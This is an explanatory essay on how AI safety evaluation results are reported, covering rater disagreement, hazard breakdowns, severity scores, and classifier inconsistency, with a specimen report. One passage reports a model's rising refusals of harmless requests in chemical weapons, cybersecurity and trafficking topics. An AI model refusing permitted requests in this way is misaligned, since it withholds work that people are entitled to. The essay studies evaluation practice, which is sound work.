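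Labels can also be misread. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, contains pairs of model responses to prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harm. Crowdworkers chose the less harmful response in each pair, and it was labelled "preferred". Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined a random tenth of the preferred responses, about 4,200 conversations. They judged 43.7% harmful, 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 11.8% acceptable. The label accurately recorded which response crowdworkers considered less harmful, but anyone who took it to mean "harmless" would have badly misjudged the data.

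### What a breakdown adds

An overall grade can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose an AILuminate reference system gives ten violating responses per thousand in each of twelve hazard categories. A new chatbot gives five per thousand in eleven categories and 60 in the twelfth, suicide and self-harm. Its total of 115 out of 12,000 is slightly better than the reference system's 120, so it earns a "Good" overall, although its hazard grades are eleven "Very Good" and one "Poor". A company might reasonably accept it for help with spreadsheets but should reject it for a counselling service.

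Choosing a fix also requires the itemised breakdown. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that preventing privacy leaks may take different methods and expertise from reducing social bias. They also criticise the Helpful and Harmless dataset for having no severity labels, so a crowdworker's question about what to write in alphabet soup counts as much as another's prompt about a violent crime.

A breakdown becomes more useful as the total approaches its maximum. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls Anthropic's test of harmful requests saturated because the model scored 99.78%. It focuses instead on refusals of harmless requests, which rose to 0.23%, from 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1, and occurred mainly in chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. This list of topics is more useful to a developer than a more precise total because it shows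 where to look.

Passing outputs sometimes need a breakdown too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested language models that consult documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The models gave the fewest unsafe answers to harmful questions when the documents were random and irrelevant, partly because they refused more often for lack of information. Refusing because the documents don't cover explosives doesn't show that a model would withhold instructions if it had them.

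### What itemising costs

A result can depend on only a few outputs. To earn an "Excellent" for one AILuminate hazard, a chatbot can have at most one violating response in 1,000, so a second would lower its grade. Human panels usually rate fewer outputs than that. Raters A and B both chose "false claim" for only four of their 100 outputs, and the 95% interval for that share is about 2% to 10%.

Checking many categories also produces false alarms. If an evaluator tests twelve categories for a change between two versions of a chatbot, and each test is independent and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The evaluator can name the most important categories in advance and treat unexpected changes in the others as leads to check on new outputs.

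The breakdown also depends on the taxonomy. According to *Section 8*, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances before testing Claude Mythos Preview. It also separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged child grooming and sexualization into one category. These changes may be sensible, but splitting a category reduces the count in each part even if the model behaves as before. A report that changes its taxonomy should therefore also give the results under the old one where it can.

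Because the totals depend on how disputed outputs are filed, a developer who had promised to reduce false claims could appear to succeed by changing the filing rule. On 11 outputs, one of raters A and B chose dangerous advice and the other chose a false claim. The shared fails include at most eight false claims if the evaluator files all 11 under dangerous advice, and at least 15 if it files them all under false claims. Publishing the filing rule and the number of disputed outputs for each pair of types would make a change of rule visible.

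Detailed records can identify raters even without their names. Suppose a report describes 100 raters using five age bands, three gender categories and five ethnic groups. That makes 75 combinations, and if each rater were equally likely to fall into any of them, about a quarter would be the only person in theirs. On a small expert panel, a job title may be enough. If a report links each rater's judgments to a profession and the panel has one pharmacist, colleagues will know if the pharmacist approved an output that gave a lethal dose.

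Publishing failed outputs can also weaken the next test, because a developer may patch those examples without fixing the underlying problem. MLCommons keeps its 12,000 official prompts confidential for a similar reason. It offers developers a separate practice set of the same size and has made a tenth of that set public. A human panel could likewise give the developer passages and reasons from one set of outputs and calculate the published results from another.

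### Equal totals, different outputs

Breaking results down by type does not necessarily reveal disagreement. Here are the totals for Raters A and B over all 100 outputs:

| Primary type | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| None (pass) | 54 | 56 |
| Dangerous advice | 20 | 20 |
| Harassment | 12 | 12 |
| False claim | 14 | 12 |

The two raters' totals differ by no more than two in any row, yet the raters chose the same failure type for only half of the outputs they both failed. Their disagreements mostly cancel out in the totals. For example, A chose dangerous advice and B chose a false claim on five outputs, and they did the reverse on six.

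In a similar case, Chehbouni and colleagues audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They labelled most conversations only once, so they checked their work by comparing two sets of labels for 400 conversations.

| Category | First set of labels | Second set of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 184 | 183 |
| Harmful | 162 | 170 |
| Acceptable | 54 | 60 |

Cohen's kappa was only 0.50. With category shares like these, the two sets must have disagreed on roughly 120 of the 400 conversations. (The second column adds up to 413, so at least one of its published figures is wrong, but a correction of that size would barely change the estimate.) In one disputed conversation, the model said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, a reply one annotator called harmful and another called acceptable.

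Chehbouni and colleagues write that the consistent distribution suggests their categorisation is reliable. That is fair for the share of the dataset that is harmful, because the disagreements had little effect on the total, but the distribution is much weaker support for the label on any particular conversation. They also used their labels to train a classifier for the rest of the dataset, a task that depends on individual labels. Its accuracy was 81% for harmful conversations and 79% for unhelpful ones, but 52% for acceptable ones. They attribute the low figure to how much that category depends on context. Inconsistent labels may also have contributed.

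Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a related problem with automated judges. They put 346 harmful questions to five language models under four conditions, ranging from no documents to a document containing the harmful answer, and collected 6,920 responses. Three classifiers judged whether each response was unsafe. The table shows the share each classifier flagged, overall and for four of the 20 subcategories.

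| Subject of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

ShieldGemma flagged only about one of the 400 responses on fraud, but it flagged more responses about weapons and violence, so its overall rate still falls between the other two. It probably flagged so few responses on fraud because none of the four policies the researchers ran it with mentions fraud. Those policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material.

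A developer who relied on LlamaGuard's results would put cyberattacks second among the 20 subcategories to fix, while one who relied on ShieldGemma's would put them eighteenth. The subcategories describe the questions, not failures the classifiers named in the responses, so this isn't a direct measure of disagreement about failure type. But a human panel could behave the same way. A fraud investigator and a pharmacist might fail the same share of responses even though each misses much of what the other catches.

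Indira Saravanan and Fraser also report that the main trends across models and document conditions were generally consistent whichever classifier they used. Totals can therefore be good enough for comparing conditions even when they are a poor guide to what needs fixing. To tell whether they are a poor guide, an evaluator needs to compare the raters' answers to the *same* outputs, which separate totals don't show.

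### What evaluators disclose now

Published safety results usually include more about type than about severity or disagreement. MLCommons publishes overall and hazard-specific grades for the English and French systems it tests, but it classifies hazards by prompt rather than by response, and the grades leave out severity. Rater disagreement is lost earlier, in the data MLCommons used to train its automated evaluator. Three people labelled each response and the majority decided the label, so a two-to-one split produced the same label as a unanimous verdict.

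Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions might identify the hazard in the response itself, replace the yes-or-no label with a gradient, and include more human ratings of each response.

Summary grades are easier to repeat than the details behind them. In its summary of the AILuminate results, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings under standard use. Readers have to go to MLCommons to find out which hazards lowered a model's grade.

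Developers' system cards mix summary figures with separate tests of particular harms. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives an overall harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points, for harmful requests. The table divides this result by whether the model used standard or extended thinking, not by failure type. Another Anthropic card has separate sections for child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and political bias. These sections help a reader concerned about one kind of harm, but they are organised by subject, and responses on the same subject can fail in different ways. A response about self-harm might give instructions, dismiss the user's distress or invent a helpline number.

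Some summaries contain no figures. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 across tests of its usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. That may be enough for a manager, but "comparably" could mean a small decline in one area and a small gain in another.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects to OpenAI's tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm because they measure only whether the model violated a policy. He would rather know whether the response helped or harmed the user. Severity ratings would address part of this objection by separating technical violations from dangerous ones, but they wouldn't identify a reply that follows every rule and still leaves the user worse off.

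Government institutes have also published itemised results. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, several countries tested two models in ten languages and five areas, including privacy and violent crime. They compared automated judgments with human ones, which shows where an automated judge is unreliable but doesn't measure how well people agree with one another.

The most detailed legal model comes from content moderation. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act normally requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service the content broke, and any use of automated tools. Most online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. A safety panel could likewise tie every failure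 to a rule and a set of facts. But Article 17 doesn't require a severity score or a record of whether moderators disagreed, because its purpose is to let a user understand and challenge one final decision.

Researchers sometimes release all the individual ratings. Jafari and colleagues published the three psychiatrists' ratings together with the chatbot responses, so others can test different ways of combining the scores. They call combined labels "arithmetic compromises" that erase each expert's professional approach. They also cite a review of major papers on training AI systems with human feedback, which found that most methodology sections gave no agreement statistics. Specialists can use the raw data to measure disagreement themselves, but few buyers or managers will analyse 1,080 ratings before making a decision.

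### A specimen report

The example below starts with a summary and adds enough detail to show where the raters disagreed. It uses the 100 outputs that Raters A and B judged, with the same verdicts, primary types and agreement figures as before. The other entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Both raters failed 40 of 100 outputs (95% interval 31% to 50%). One rater failed another 10. Neither failed the remaining 50. |
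| Agreement on verdict | 90 of 100 outputs; kappa 0.80 (0.68 to 0.92) |
| Agreement on primary type | 20 of 40 shared fails; kappa 0.23 (−0.01 to 0.47) |
| Sample | One reply to each of 100 prompts, drawn at random from 2,000 prompts about health |
| Taxonomy | Version 1.2: dangerous advice, harassment, false claim and "Other", which neither rater used |
| Panel | Two trained raters with clinical experience, who worked separately and did not know which chatbot they were judging |
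| Review | A second pass and discussion covered the 10 split verdicts and the 20 shared fails with different types |

A manager can stop reading after the first row. If the company's limit is a 5% failure rate, the chatbot is far over it whether the manager counts 40 failures or 50.

The next table is for the engineer. It covers only the 40 outputs that both raters failed.

| Failure type | Named by both | Named by either | After review |
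|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 10 | 26 | 22 to 25 |
| Harassment | 6 | 15 | 12 to 14 |
| False claim | 4 | 19 | 12 to 15 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 46 to 54 |

The "named by either" column adds up to 60, although there are 40 outputs, because each of the 20 outputs with a disputed type appears in two rows. The "named by both" column adds up to 20 because it leaves out the disputed outputs. A pie chart of either column would be misleading.

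Before the review, an evaluator should write "dangerous advice: 10 to 26" rather than choose a number in between. The range reflects the raters' disagreement and is not a confidence interval, so the true number could lie outside it if both raters missed the same failures. The range is also too wide to rank the failure types. If all 16 disputes involving dangerous advice went to the other label, dangerous advice would stay at 10 and false claims would rise to at least 15.

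If these ranges included the ten outputs that only one rater failed, they would be wider, with upper figures of 30, 18 and 22. Leaving those outputs out is reasonable in a table about shared fails, but the report should disclose the omission because they may include a real failure that one rater missed.

The disputes themselves need a table with the raters' reasons and what the review decided:

| Types the raters named | Outputs | Most common reason for the difference | Result of review |
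|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice and false claim | 11 | One rater cited the likely injury and the other cited the untrue statement in the same passage | Both present: 5. Advice only: 3. False claim only: 1. Unresolved: 2. |
| Dangerous advice and harassment | 5 | One rater read the instruction as a taunt | Both present: 3. Advice only: 1. Unresolved: 1. |
| Harassment and false claim | 4 | The raters cited different sentences | Both present: 2. Harassment only: 1. Unresolved: 1. |

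In 10 of the 20 disputes, each rater named a real failure that the other left out, and an engineer would need to fix both.

The ranges after review are narrower because only four disputes remain unresolved. The last column, which gives these ranges, counts every listed type that the raters accepted as present, while the first two count only primary types. An evaluator who printed only the last column could make it seem that false claims were obvious from the start, when the raters had originally agreed on four.

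The review also resolved nine of the ten outputs on which the raters had split, four as fails and five as passes. The report should give both the original count of 40 shared fails and the reviewed count of 44, with the kappas still calculated from the original forms. The table of types leaves out the four added fails so that its columns remain comparable.

For severity, the specimen uses only the 20 outputs on which the raters originally agreed about the failure type, because their scores then describe the same kind of failure. Each output contributes two scores.

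| Failure type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Outputs that both raters scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice (10 outputs) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harassment (6 outputs) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False claim (4 outputs) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last column matters to a reader with a severity threshold. Dangerous advice received 13 scores of 4 or 5. Both raters scored it that high on five outputs, and only one rater did on three others. The hospital that accepts no dangerous advice at level 4 should look at all eight outputs.

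The published version should not state Rater A's or Rater B's profession, because with two raters that would amount to naming them. The evaluator can keep the rater-level record in a restricted archive and let researchers apply to use it. Even if the raters agree to publication, the record should leave out personal details not needed to check the results.

The tables are useful in the specimen because the chatbot failed so often. If it had failed only four times, the breakdown would consist mostly of zeros and ones, and the evaluator would do better to describe each failure in a sentence, including what the raters disagreed about.
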